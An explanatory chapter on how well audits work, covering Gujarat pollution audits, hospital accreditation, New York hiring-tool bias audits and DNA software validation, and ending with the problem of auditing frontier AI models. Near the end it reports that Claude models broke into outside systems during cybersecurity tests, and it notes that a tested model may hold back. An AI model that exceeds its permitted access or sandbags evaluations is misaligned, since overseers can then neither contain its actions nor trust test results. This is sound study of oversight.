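In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered factories likely to pollute heavily to submit an environmental audit every year. An auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled the waste water and chimney gases, and sent a report to the factory and the state's pollution regulator. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and a new certificate every two years. A firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and an auditor who filed a false report could lose the right to practise.

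Each factory hired its own auditor, and an auditor who reported high pollution could expect to lose the client. A reputation for leniency brought in work. Factories paid about $480 on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about $800. Some auditors would reportedly sell a report for $200 to $300. At these prices, auditors can't always have taken the readings they reported.

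Regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the audits produced unreliable information. The regulator gave the reports little more than a formal review. Factory owners sued to have the audits abolished, arguing that the regulator did not follow them up, but lost. This is an unusually clear example of audits carried out just for the sake of having them done. It differs from Power's account in that the people closest to the audits did not find them reassuring. The audits continued because the law required them, and a factory that failed to submit one risked losing its water and electricity.

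Working with the regulator, Duflo and colleagues changed the rules for about half of 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, again by lottery. At these factories:

- The researchers assigned an auditor at random, and the factory could not choose another.
- The auditor received a flat fee of about $900 from a central fund, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
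- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half earned $1,050 for each audit and the least accurate quarter $700.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of factories under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 93% of the factories were within the legal limit for dust in chimney gases, but the colleges found that 59% were above it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' dust readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. The auditors' readings clustered just below the level at which penalties began, much as English ambulance times clustered at eight minutes.

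Across all the pollutants, the new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%:

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to the colleges | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Lowest possible share of excessive readings that auditors passed | 65% | 14% |

The last row gives a figure that nobody can calculate in most fields, but here it follows from the other two rows. Under the old rules, 44% of readings were too high, but auditors reported only 15% as too high. Even if every reading they failed was in fact too high, they must have passed the other 29%, about two-thirds of the excessive readings. If they also failed some acceptable readings, they passed an even larger share of the excessive ones.

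The same auditors, with the same training and equipment, told the truth more often when they would no longer lose the client for it, so the result is not explained by better auditors being drawn to the better-paid work. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each of these firms with itself and found that its readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at the factories where the new rules applied.

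The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed, though two results offer hints. The pollution that auditors reported jumped at the start of the second year, just as the accuracy bonus began. Auditors who had recently had a backcheck also became more accurate at factories under the old rules, perhaps because they realised they might be checked there too. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depended on one another. An auditor who earned more but faced no backchecks could keep the money without reporting more accurately, and backchecks would do less if factories could still choose the most lenient auditor.

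It also mattered that the colleges took new samples from the same pipes and chimneys, because the auditors' files would have shown them only readings just below the limit.

### Cleaner water, but few more legal factories

About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured pollution at the factories again. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower where the new rules had applied. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, which was 0.30 standard deviations lower, and there was no clear change in air pollution.

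Biochemical oxygen demand, one measure of water pollution, is the amount of oxygen that microbes use up as they break down waste. The limit was 30 milligrams per litre, but readings averaged 191 at factories whose waste water received no further treatment. If this measure fell by the average for water pollution measures, it fell by about 61 milligrams per litre. A factory that started at 191 would then be at 130, a large improvement but still more than four times the limit.

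This helps explain why the share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The way the regulator responded to violations explains more. When a reading was less than one and a half times the limit, fewer than 10% of the regulator's responses were threats of closure or orders to cut off electricity. When a reading was more than ten times the limit, more than 70% were. The factories that cleaned up were the dirtiest ones, which had the most to fear from an honest report. An honest auditor made little difference to factories slightly over the limit.

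The average also depends partly on a few factories under the old rules that had extremely high readings. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated fall in pollution shrank from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. They had reason to think the extreme readings were genuine, because those factories had long records of violations, but the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

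They tentatively estimated the cost of the reform at $1,300 per factory and the benefit of lower pollution at $7,300. The experiment lasted only two years, and they warned that the backcheck staff might eventually have begun colluding with the auditors.

### Hospitals and safety audits

The evidence from hospitals is much less clear. A US hospital can seek accreditation from an independent body such as the Joint Commission, or have a state agency survey it instead. Lam, Figueroa and colleagues (2018), in *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals*, compared 4,400 hospitals, of which 3,337 were accredited. Among older patients with common medical conditions, 10.2% died within 30 days at accredited hospitals and 10.6% at the others, a gap that did not meet the statistical threshold the researchers had set in advance. Patients of accredited hospitals were slightly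 less likely to be readmitted within 30 days. Commins (2018) reported in *Patient Outcomes No Better For Joint Commission–Accredited Hospitals Than Peers* that hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission did no better than those accredited by its lesser-known competitors.

Every hospital in the comparison had some outside check, so the study can suggest only that accreditation adds little to what a state survey achieves, not that it does nothing for patients. Hospitals also chose whether to be accredited, so the accredited ones may have differed from the others in ways the researchers could not measure or adjust for.

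Pellegrini (2019), a surgeon, defended accreditation in a column for the American College of Surgeons, citing 170 published articles with a statistical analysis, 79% of which favoured accreditation or certification. A count like this gives weak studies as much weight as strong ones. Pellegrini also argued that researchers should look at the outcomes accreditation is meant to improve. That is reasonable, but patients who see a hospital's certificate probably assume that accreditation is meant to improve survival.

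*The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a systematic review, is more useful because it separates out the studies of clinical outcomes. Of these, 15 found a benefit, five found no benefit, and none found overall harm. Some found fewer deaths at hospitals that complied closely with the standards than at hospitals that did not. But a well-managed hospital might be good at both complying with standards and preventing deaths, even if the standards themselves saved no one. In South Korea, *Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases* found that deaths from heart attacks and strokes fell after hospitals gained accreditation. The study compared the same hospitals before and after, so it can't rule out that treatment for both conditions was improving anyway.

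*Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compares patients admitted during Joint Commission surveys with those admitted in the few weeks before or after. Because the surveyors arrive without warning, the two groups should be much alike. At 1,984 hospitals, about 7.0% of patients admitted during a survey died within 30 days, compared with 7.2% of those admitted in the surrounding weeks. The difference is small, but it suggests that staff take more care while someone is watching and that some of this care disappears when the surveyors leave, which comparing hospitals by their certificates would not reveal.

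Safety audits in other workplaces raise a similar doubt, because researchers have mostly studied what the audits lead companies to fix, not how many people get hurt. In *Audit masquerade*, the safety researchers Ben Hutchinson, Sidney Dekker and Drew Rae sorted 327 corrective actions from safety audits by whether they dealt with hazards or with paperwork, and found that the actions were only weakly connected to physical safety. Hutchinson said on the podcast The Safety of Work that he had become disillusioned with how much safety work he had to do, because "it wasn't helping". An earlier article, *Weighing the pig never made it heavier* (2011), argued that audits of safety management systems had become a ritual, partly because companies produced paperwork for the audit and pursued a good score instead of a safe workplace.

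An audit fails if a forklift has faulty brakes and the auditor demands only a new signature on the maintenance form. But paperwork fixes can matter, because a missing maintenance record may be the first sign that nobody has serviced the forklift, just as missing receipts pointed to missing gravel in Indonesia. The classification is good evidence of where auditors direct a company's attention. Researchers would need to compare injuries at similar workplaces with and without the audits to find out whether that attention is wasted.

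### Two certificates and two disasters

On 11 September 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi killed more than 250 people. About three weeks earlier, the Italian certification company RINA had certified the factory under SA8000, a private standard for working conditions that includes health and safety. A local partner of RINA had inspected the factory. Pakistani investigators found that barred windows and locked doors had trapped the workers. A court later convicted two men of arson, but workers need usable exits whatever the cause of a fire, and an inspector can check whether doors are locked.

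In the other case, the auditors did measure the danger. On 25 January 2019, a dam that held mining waste collapsed near the Brazilian town of Brumadinho and killed 270 people. It belonged to Vale, one of the world's largest producers of iron ore. The Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German certification company, had declared the dam stable in June and September 2018, even though its engineers had calculated a factor of safety of 1.09. This factor compares the strength of a dam with the forces acting on it. A dam with a factor of 1 is about to fail, and engineers usually wanted at least 1.3 for the kind of collapse TÜV SÜD was considering.

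Brazilian prosecutors charged employees of both companies with homicide. They alleged that Vale had dropped another engineering firm after it refused to certify the dam. Investigators also found a message in which a TÜV SÜD engineer predicted that Vale would press their firm to sign even if the dam did not pass. The US Securities and Exchange Commission sued Vale in 2022, alleging that it had manipulated dam safety audits, and Vale settled the following year.

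Investigators have criticised audits after other industrial accidents. Allford's *The process safety audit* mentions the 2005 explosion at the Texas City refinery and the fire at the Buncefield fuel depot in Britain the same year. Like the BCCI and Maxwell scandals, these cases cannot show how often audits fail.

### Which audits changed what people did?

The clearest difference between these cases is whether the auditee could replace an auditor who reported bad news. Gujarat's factories could until the experiment stopped them, and Vale allegedly did. Villages in Indonesia and municipalities in Brazil could not. Gujarat is the strongest evidence because the same audit firms behaved differently under the two arrangements. But an independent auditor does not guarantee a better outcome. American hospitals can choose their accreditor but not their state surveyor, yet Lam and colleagues did not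 find that patients did better under the state surveys.

Measuring the work directly also helps less than one might expect if the auditor depends on the client. The engineers at Brumadinho had a figure that should have worried them. Independent auditors in Indonesia mostly found fault with ledgers, yet they still deterred theft. These cases count against the view that audits fail mainly because they check records. Checking records seems reasonable when they are hard to falsify and the auditor has no reason to overlook gaps.

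Even an honest audit gives the auditee little reason to change unless a bad report has consequences, whoever hired the auditor. Gujarat's regulator punished the worst polluters, and only they cleaned up. In Indonesia, Olken found that audits had the largest effect where the village head faced re-election within two years. In those villages, expecting an audit reduced missing spending to about 6%.

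These conclusions come from a handful of studies in very different places. The best of them measured gravel and pollution, for which there are units that everyone accepts, so researchers could check the auditors' work. That advantage has little to do with how the audits worked. An experiment like the one in Gujarat would fail in a university or a nursery, because a second assessor sent to check the first one's work would have nothing firmer to measure.

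## What do existing audits and certificates of algorithms check?

The audits of algorithms that laws and standards now require often make little use of direct testing. An auditor can rerun a program on the same inputs, or give it new inputs whose correct answers she already knows, and have the results the same day. This makes an algorithm seem easier to audit than a university or a nursery.

### A score that a lottery would pass

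New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The law covers software that scores or sorts job applicants, or staff seeking promotion, if the employer gives the output more weight than anything else or lets it overrule other evidence. Each year an independent auditor must compare how the tool treats people of different sexes and races. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that it uses the tool.

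The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most successful group. If a tool selects 40% of men and 34% of women, the ratio for women is:

34% / 40% = 0.85

American regulators have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces it, explains in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) that the law does not require employers to act on a bad result, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

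The impact ratio compares groups with each other and does not measure whether the people selected meet the requirements of the job. A tool that ignored the applications and picked 40% of applicants by lottery would select about 400 of 1,000 men and 400 of 1,000 women, so its ratio would be close to 1. The employer could publish this result while hiring people who cannot do the job. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), who once chaired the federal agency that enforces American civil rights law, argues that the question to ask of any screening device under that law is whether it measures what the job requires.

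The ratio is still useful for showing large differences in selection rates. A tool that selected 40% of men and 10% of women would score 0.25, which women thinking of applying would want to know. But even as a measure of unequal treatment, the ratio can mislead when the sample is small. With 50 men and 50 women, the lottery would produce a ratio below 0.8 more than a third of the time by chance. The city leaves auditors to decide how much data is enough.

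Audits of tools that give scores can also miss a disparity in who gets interviewed, because the auditor only has to count how many people in each group scored above the median. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 250 of each score above it. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1. But the employer interviews only the 50 applicants with the highest scores, and 40 of them are men. It has interviewed 8% of the men and 2% of the women, a ratio of 0.25, but no one has to calculate that ratio.

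In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected the 116 audits under the law that they could find up to November 2024. Three-quarters of the reports used data from real applicants. Others used test data. The city allows this when there are too few real applicants, and it sets no requirements for the test data. In at least one case, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores from the same range come out about equal for every group, whatever the tool does, so that audit could not detect bias in the tool.

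Missing data was a more common problem. Many applicants do not state their race or sex, and 83% of the audits left some people out for this reason. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9, but another 20 applicants did not state their sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, it selected 45 of 120 women, or 37.5%, and the ratio falls to 0.75. Gerchick and colleagues did this kind of calculation wherever an audit disclosed the number of missing applicants. In the worst case, which is unlikely because it puts all the missing people in one group, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. If the missing people divide among the groups in the same proportions as everyone else, the share falls to 28%.

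A reader may also have trouble finding out whose applicants the auditor studied. Employers that use the same tool can pool their data, and an employer using it for the first time can rely on an audit that includes no data from its own applicants.

### One problem or seventeen

In the autumn of 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for audits as a job seeker would, for up to half an hour per employer. Among 391 employers, the students found 18 that had published an audit and 13 that had posted a notice to applicants.

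The other employers may not have broken the law, because each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its software. Two companies can use the same program and reach different answers, depending on how much weight they say they give its output. An employer without a published audit may use no such tool, may think its tool is exempt, or may have put the audit on a page that the students never found. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders cannot tell whether a missing audit is a violation. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' follow-up questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

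Some employers had also paid for an audit without publishing it, according to auditors whom some of the same researchers interviewed. An employer that hides a bad result risks a fine of up to $1,500 a day if anyone finds out that it should have published, but publishing may give a rejected applicant evidence for a much more expensive lawsuit. A New York employer can withhold an honest auditor's report, a different problem from the one in Gujarat, where auditors shaded their reports to keep their clients.

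The published results are what one would expect if employers often withheld unfavorable numbers. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues found were below 0.8. In Gerchick and colleagues' larger collection, however, 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. The two figures are compatible because one audit can contain dozens of ratios, and a single low one puts it in the 53%. Employers do publish some unfavorable numbers, but nobody knows how many they withhold.

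The city agency could have investigated, but it mostly waited for complaints. In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller judged the agency's first two years of enforcement ineffective. State auditors had called the city's hotline with test complaints about hiring tools. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the calls never reached the right agency. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was advised to complain to the employer. Their consulting firm carries out audits under the law, so it stands to gain from stricter enforcement.

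The agency had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential violations involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. DLA Piper reports that city staff did not use their workbook for such reviews or consult the city's technology office, although both were available to them.

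The agency took the names of all 32 companies from lists that researchers had compiled, so every one had published an audit, and neither review could have found an employer that used a tool without publishing one. The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations, but it received few complaints because the hotline sends callers elsewhere, so it would have seen no such evidence even if violations were widespread. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to study why complaints were so rare or to investigate all the potential violations.

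The Comptroller's work is itself an audit, and it found a great deal. The state auditors were independent of the agency and repeated its work instead of checking that it had been done. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) suggests enforcement may now become stricter. The agency has a new commissioner, more money and a research division. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools.

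### Five audits of DNA software

An employer never learns how well the applicants it rejected would have done the job, but a forensic laboratory can mix DNA from known people and check whether a program identifies them.

Police often find traces on a gun or a shoe that contain several people's DNA. An analyst gives the mixture and a suspect's DNA profile to a program, which calculates a likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1,000 means the evidence is 1,000 times more probable if the suspect's DNA is in the mixture than if it is not. STRmix, one of the two leading programs, has been used in more than 690,000 criminal cases worldwide, according to its makers.

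A laboratory has to test such a program itself before using it on real cases. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) treats these tests as audits because the laboratory did not write the software, though it wants to use it. ASB 018, a standard published by an American forensic science body in 2020, sets out what the tests should include. Its main purpose is to establish which kinds of sample the program handles reliably, so that laboratories do not use it on others. Federal judges have excluded results because a sample fell outside the range that the laboratory had tested. In another case, the judge counted compliance with the standard in favour of admitting the evidence.

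Jin and colleagues found five public reports on STRmix that laboratories in New York City, Colorado, Florida and Maryland had completed between 2016 and 2024. They listed everything the standard says a laboratory "shall" do and gave each unclear requirement its most permissive reading. All five audits complied on that reading, but they fell short of the aims stated in the standard and its factsheet.

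The largest gap concerned the analyst's estimate of how many people contributed to the mixture. The analyst has to enter this number into the program, but in a real case nobody knows it. The Florida and Maryland laboratories entered the true number in their main tests. When the New York laboratory used its analysts' estimates, they were too low for 25 of 40 five-person mixtures, which caused some of the program's failures to recognise a true contributor.

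None of the laboratories clearly stated in advance what error rate it would accept. In Maryland's tests, the program wrongly pointed towards people who had not contributed in up to 1.3% of comparisons, and away from people who had contributed in up to 16%. The laboratory concluded that the program had performed "as expected", but without a stated limit it is unclear what result would have counted as a failure.

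In all five audits, the laboratories tested accuracy by comparing the program's answers with separately calculated ones, but only for samples from one person, which are among the easiest. The standard also considers simple two-person mixtures suitable for this test. The reports tended to describe the program's mistakes as "not unexpected". According to one of the New York reports, a trained analyst would recognise a certain kind of error, but the laboratory had not tested whether analysts did. None of the laboratories ruled out any kind of sample because of the errors.

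The wording of the standard allowed all of this:

| Wording in the standard | What it seems meant to achieve | What a laboratory could do and still comply |
|---|---|---|
| "address" accuracy and three other measures | Compare results with limits set in advance | Report the results and describe them as high |
| "consider" the effect of a wrong number of contributors | Find out how often analysts' mistakes lead to wrong results | Change the number and note whether the likelihood ratio rises or falls |
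| "sufficient" studies | Test enough samples for a reliable estimate | Test two samples without explaining why two are enough |
| "limitations", which it never defines | Stop using the program on samples it handles badly | Set no limits on its use |
| "incumbent upon" laboratories to keep results for outsiders to examine | Let others check and repeat the tests | Describe the samples as "varying" |

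Splitting one question into two requirements also meant that a laboratory could meet both without finding out how often the program goes wrong when analysts guess the number of contributors, as they do in real cases. The laboratory could measure the program's errors using the true number, then vary the number in a separate test that did not measure errors.

The laboratories had finished three of the five audits before the standard existed, and the report on a fourth did not mention it. All four could still pass, so the standard did not require the laboratories to change anything. Jin and colleagues ask whether its purpose was to improve laboratories' practice or to make existing practice look legitimate. The second possibility is very close to Power's claim that an organisation gains legitimacy by submitting to an audit, whatever the audit involves.

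The researchers' sample is small, since perhaps a hundred such reports exist and most are not public. A strict assessor might have failed some of the audits they passed. Two of the five researchers often testify as expert witnesses in cases involving this software, so they know it unusually well and may be sceptical of it. STRmix may be very reliable, but a judge can't conclude that from a laboratory's compliance with this standard.

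Jin and colleagues propose a modest remedy in which the standard would require each laboratory to write down, before it starts testing, the samples it intends to analyse and the errors it will accept. Each laboratory would set its own limits because laboratories handle different kinds of cases, and one error limit might not suit them all. A defence lawyer could then hold the laboratory to the limits it set.

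### When a weak audit makes a system look better

In *Algorithmic Auditing* (2022), Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu warned of audit-washing, in which a weak audit lends credibility to an inadequate system. They argued that the public learns little from the word "audit" without knowing who is checking what, why, and against which standard.

Several claims about audits in New York went beyond what the audits checked. One software company wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the published version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group. An auditor declared that tools had "passed" its tests although it lacked data on the race or sex of most applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. Companies only had to have some ratios calculated and publish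 them, but journalists reported in 2023 that they would have to prove their hiring software was not sexist or racist.

Audit-washing requires both a weak audit and a bad system, and it is much harder to show that the system is bad. If a hiring tool is fair, applicants who believe so because of a useless audit are still correct. To show that an employer is using its audit to hide discrimination, someone would have to do a better audit of the same tool, and the employer controls the data.

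### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

A company can also obtain a certificate without anyone calculating a ratio. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and procedures through which an organisation develops or uses AI. It follows the same approach as BS 5750, a quality standard under which a hotel could be certified even if it served cold toast.

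Suppose a company that sells hiring software applies for the certificate. An auditor from a certification body checks that the company has an AI policy and has considered how its product could harm people. If the company has identified discrimination as a risk, she looks for the person responsible, a plan for dealing with it, and records showing that staff followed the plan. She also checks that the company audits itself and that senior managers review the results. She may well read the company's own bias tests, but she does not have to repeat them, and the standard sets no limit on the difference between men's and women's results. Two companies whose tools score 0.95 and 0.60 could both be certified if each had followed its procedures and recorded its reasons.

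The certificate can still be useful to a customer, because a company that has put someone in charge of discrimination complaints will probably notice a faulty update sooner than one that has not. But the customer needs to check the scope on the certificate, since a large company may have only some of its products or offices certified.

Developers of the most capable models have sought this certificate too. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, announced in January 2025 that it had obtained one. The certificate covers how the company manages its AI work, not whether Claude is safe, which would depend on tests of the model itself.

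### Large platforms and their accountants

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires a yearly independent audit of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess the serious risks from their services, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children, and take steps to reduce them. The auditor gives an opinion on whether the company has met these and other duties. The audit of the risk assessment is largely control of control, since the platform examines its own recommendation algorithm and the auditor checks how well it did so.

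The law is stricter than New York's in several ways. In the year before the audit, the auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the matters being audited, and the fee must not depend on the result. The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments or negative. The platform has a month to respond to the auditor's recommendations and must justify rejecting any of them. The reports eventually become public. But the platform still chooses and pays the auditor, as the factories did in Gujarat.

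Petros Terzis, Michael Veale and Noëlle Gaumann (2024) warned in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* that traditional audit firms would dominate algorithm auditing. They feared that the methods researchers had spent years developing to test what algorithms do to people would give way to the firms' standard procedures, or get lost among subcontractors and tight deadlines.

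Platforms published the first round of reports in late 2024. EY had audited Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG had audited TikTok. Both are "Big Four" accounting firms, which fits the prediction about who would get the work. But Holistic AI, a specialist company, audited Wikipedia. It also produced a fifth of the New York reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection. Some of the auditors reached negative conclusions about the platforms that paid them.

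The prediction about quality is harder to check. A negative conclusion may concern anything from a missing notice to a dangerous algorithm, and readers cannot tell how many problems an auditor overlooked. To find out, someone would have to repeat a random selection of the auditors' tests, as the engineering colleges did with readings from chimneys and drains.

### Auditors whom nobody hired

*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes auditors who have a contract with the company they examine from those who have none, such as journalists, academics and campaigners. Contracted auditors usually get access to the system, but the company pays them and has often chosen them. Auditors without a contract can examine whatever worries them, but they struggle to get data, and companies may retaliate or attack their methods.

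*Gender Shades*, published in 2018 by the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested three companies' programs for classifying faces as male or female, using photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Africa and Europe. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. All three companies released new versions within seven months. In a follow-up, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini found that the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group.

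The comparison suggests that naming the companies made a difference, although the choice of companies was not random. The follow-up also used the same set of photographs, so the companies' systems could have improved more on those faces than on others.

Academics found a more consequential fault in a program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) compared its scores with the patients' medical records and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The program predicted the cost of a patient's care, and hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Its designers had used cost in place of need, much as value-for-money auditors had done. Correcting the fault would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected for extra care from 17.7% to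 46.5%. The manufacturer confirmed the problem in its own data and worked with the researchers on a version that reduced the bias by 84%.

Journalists at ProPublica reached a more disputed result in 2016, when they examined COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will commit another crime. Among people in a Florida county who did not reoffend within two years, it had rated 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. The company behind COMPAS replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. The data supported both claims. Mathematicians then showed that an imperfect score generally cannot be fair in both senses if one group reoffends more often than the other. The journalists had exposed a choice between these kinds of fairness that the designers had made on behalf of judges and defendants, though people disagree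 about whether it was the wrong one.

These examples are a reason not to dismiss audits of algorithms as rituals. In each, the auditors compared the program with evidence that did not come from its maker: photographs of people whose sex they knew, medical records, or later arrests. But the examples are famous because they succeeded. Birhane and colleagues reviewed 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, along with work by journalists, campaigners, regulators, law firms and consultants. They concluded that it was fairly uncommon for an audit to lead to the results its auditors wanted, such as a redesigned product, a recall or a new rule. Their academic sample came from computing conferences and left out journals such as *Science*, which published the hospital study, so it may have missed some of the most influential audits.

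Obermeyer and colleagues could make their comparison because they had both the program's scores and the patients' records, which outside auditors rarely get. The Digital Services Act lets researchers approved by a national regulator request internal data from large platforms to study the risks those platforms create. New York's law gives researchers no such right, so anyone who doubts a published impact ratio has to ask the employer for the applications used to calculate it.

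## Can an auditor vouch for an AI model that nobody fully understands?

The researchers who found the fault in the hospital program could check its scores against medical records. An auditor of a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, could have complete access to the model and still have no comparable records. People use the same model to write software, draft a will and talk about a divorce, and nobody has a list of the right answers.

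A model's behaviour comes out of its training, and developers do not write it down in advance. They begin with a network that contains billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. A training program changes the weights repeatedly until the network predicts text well, and further training rewards the kinds of answer the developers want. The developers choose the data and the rewards, but they learn much of what the model can do by trying it.

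Each entry in a hotel's ledger records one event, such as a guest's payment on 4 May, and accounting rules define when the entry is correct. An auditor can trace it to a bank statement, and the bookkeeper can correct it without changing the next one. A single weight in an AI model usually doesn't represent anything a person could name, and changing it may affect the answers to many unrelated questions. There is also no full specification to check the model against. Developers publish partial ones, such as the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude, but no document could list every situation in which a model might go wrong.

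Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, separate auditability from explainability. Under their definition, an auditor can assess an AI system against a standard even if nobody can explain how it reaches its answers, as long as the developer keeps documents, logs and traceable data. They cite Power's essay on making things auditable, but they recommend the practice, which he viewed with suspicion. A developer could keep every record they ask for without making its model any less opaque. Verma and colleagues still count opacity as a barrier to auditing, and they add that many developers regard documentation as optional work that slows them down.

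### Records, tests and internals

An auditor can examine the developer's documents and procedures, the model's behaviour in tests, and the activity inside the model. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, considered a mixture of such evidence in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The evidence included tests of what the models could do, an audit of how well their behaviour matched Anthropic's intentions, trials on deliberately flawed models, observations of behaviour, and safeguards.

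An auditor can learn from documents who approved a release, which tests preceded it and what the company did about the results. This supports a conclusion about the company's process, but it is little evidence about the model unless the process is known to catch dangerous behaviour, just as a bookkeeper's initials don't establish that the bookings are correct. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard exists for what a rigorous audit of such a model involves. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents can get no more done than one with none. He wants auditors to have access to people above all.

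Even a thorough search can miss incidents if someone leaves out relevant records. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three such incidents but missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Staff came across that set, which contained a fourth incident, in August while assembling files for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents but no others as serious.

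Here, preparing for an outside check turned up something the company's own search had missed. Power's theory of audit trails focuses on how preparing for an audit changes people's idea of their work, but this preparation can also lead them to check things they had forgotten about.

Tests of behaviour, which developers call model evaluations, get closer to what people worry about, but they are better at showing that a model can do something than that it can't. A model that writes a working computer virus once has shown that it can, but a hundred failures could mean that it can't, that the testers asked badly, or that it held back.

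An auditor who has a model's weights can calculate every number the network produces on the way to an answer, but it is hard to work out what the numbers mean. Researchers can find patterns of activity that go with a concept such as deception, strengthen or suppress a pattern, and see whether the answers change. A newer technique trains one copy of the model to describe the activity in words and a second copy to rebuild the activity from the description. The training rewards accurate rebuilding and does not directly reward true descriptions, although the descriptions can still be informative. These methods can support a claim about one pattern in the cases the auditor examined, but nobody can yet use them to list everything a model might do.

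| What the auditor examines | What a good result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and procedures | The company followed its process for testing and release | Whether the process catches dangerous behaviour |
| Behaviour in tests | The model rarely fails in situations like the tests | Situations unlike the tests |
| Internals | A known pattern was absent in the cases examined | Patterns that nobody knows how to recognise |

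### What 10,000 clean tests allow

Most evidence about frontier models comes from tests, and the formula that told the hotel accountant to check 59 bookings also works for these. Suppose an auditor gives a model 10,000 independent tests, drawn at random from the ways people use it, and it passes them all. She wants the highest failure rate *p* that would still leave a 5% chance of such a clean run:

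(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10,000) ≈ 0.0003

The auditor can say with 95% confidence that the model fails in fewer than about 0.03% of uses. That would be an impressive result for a hotel, but if people use the model 100 million times a day, a 0.03% failure rate would mean 30,000 failures a day.

The figure of 30,000 is a ceiling, and the true number could be zero. To lower the ceiling to one failure a day, she would need about 300 million tests without a failure, equal to three full days of public use. How much 30,000 failures would matter depends on what she counted as a failure, since giving that many people usable instructions for a weapon would be far worse than giving them the wrong date for a battle.

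The tests also have to be independent. Test-writers often take one scenario and change the names and details to produce hundreds of versions. If the 10,000 tests are 50 scenarios with 200 versions each, and the model treats all versions of a scenario alike, she effectively has 50 tests. The ceiling on the failure rate is then 5.8%, or 5.8 million failures a day.

To find rare and serious failures, testers usually write requests designed to make the model misbehave, rather than rely on random samples. A model that passes a month of these tests has handled harder requests than it would meet in ordinary use. But the formula doesn't apply here, because nobody knows how the testers' requests compare with those of 100 million users, some of whom will be more persistent or inventive than the testers.

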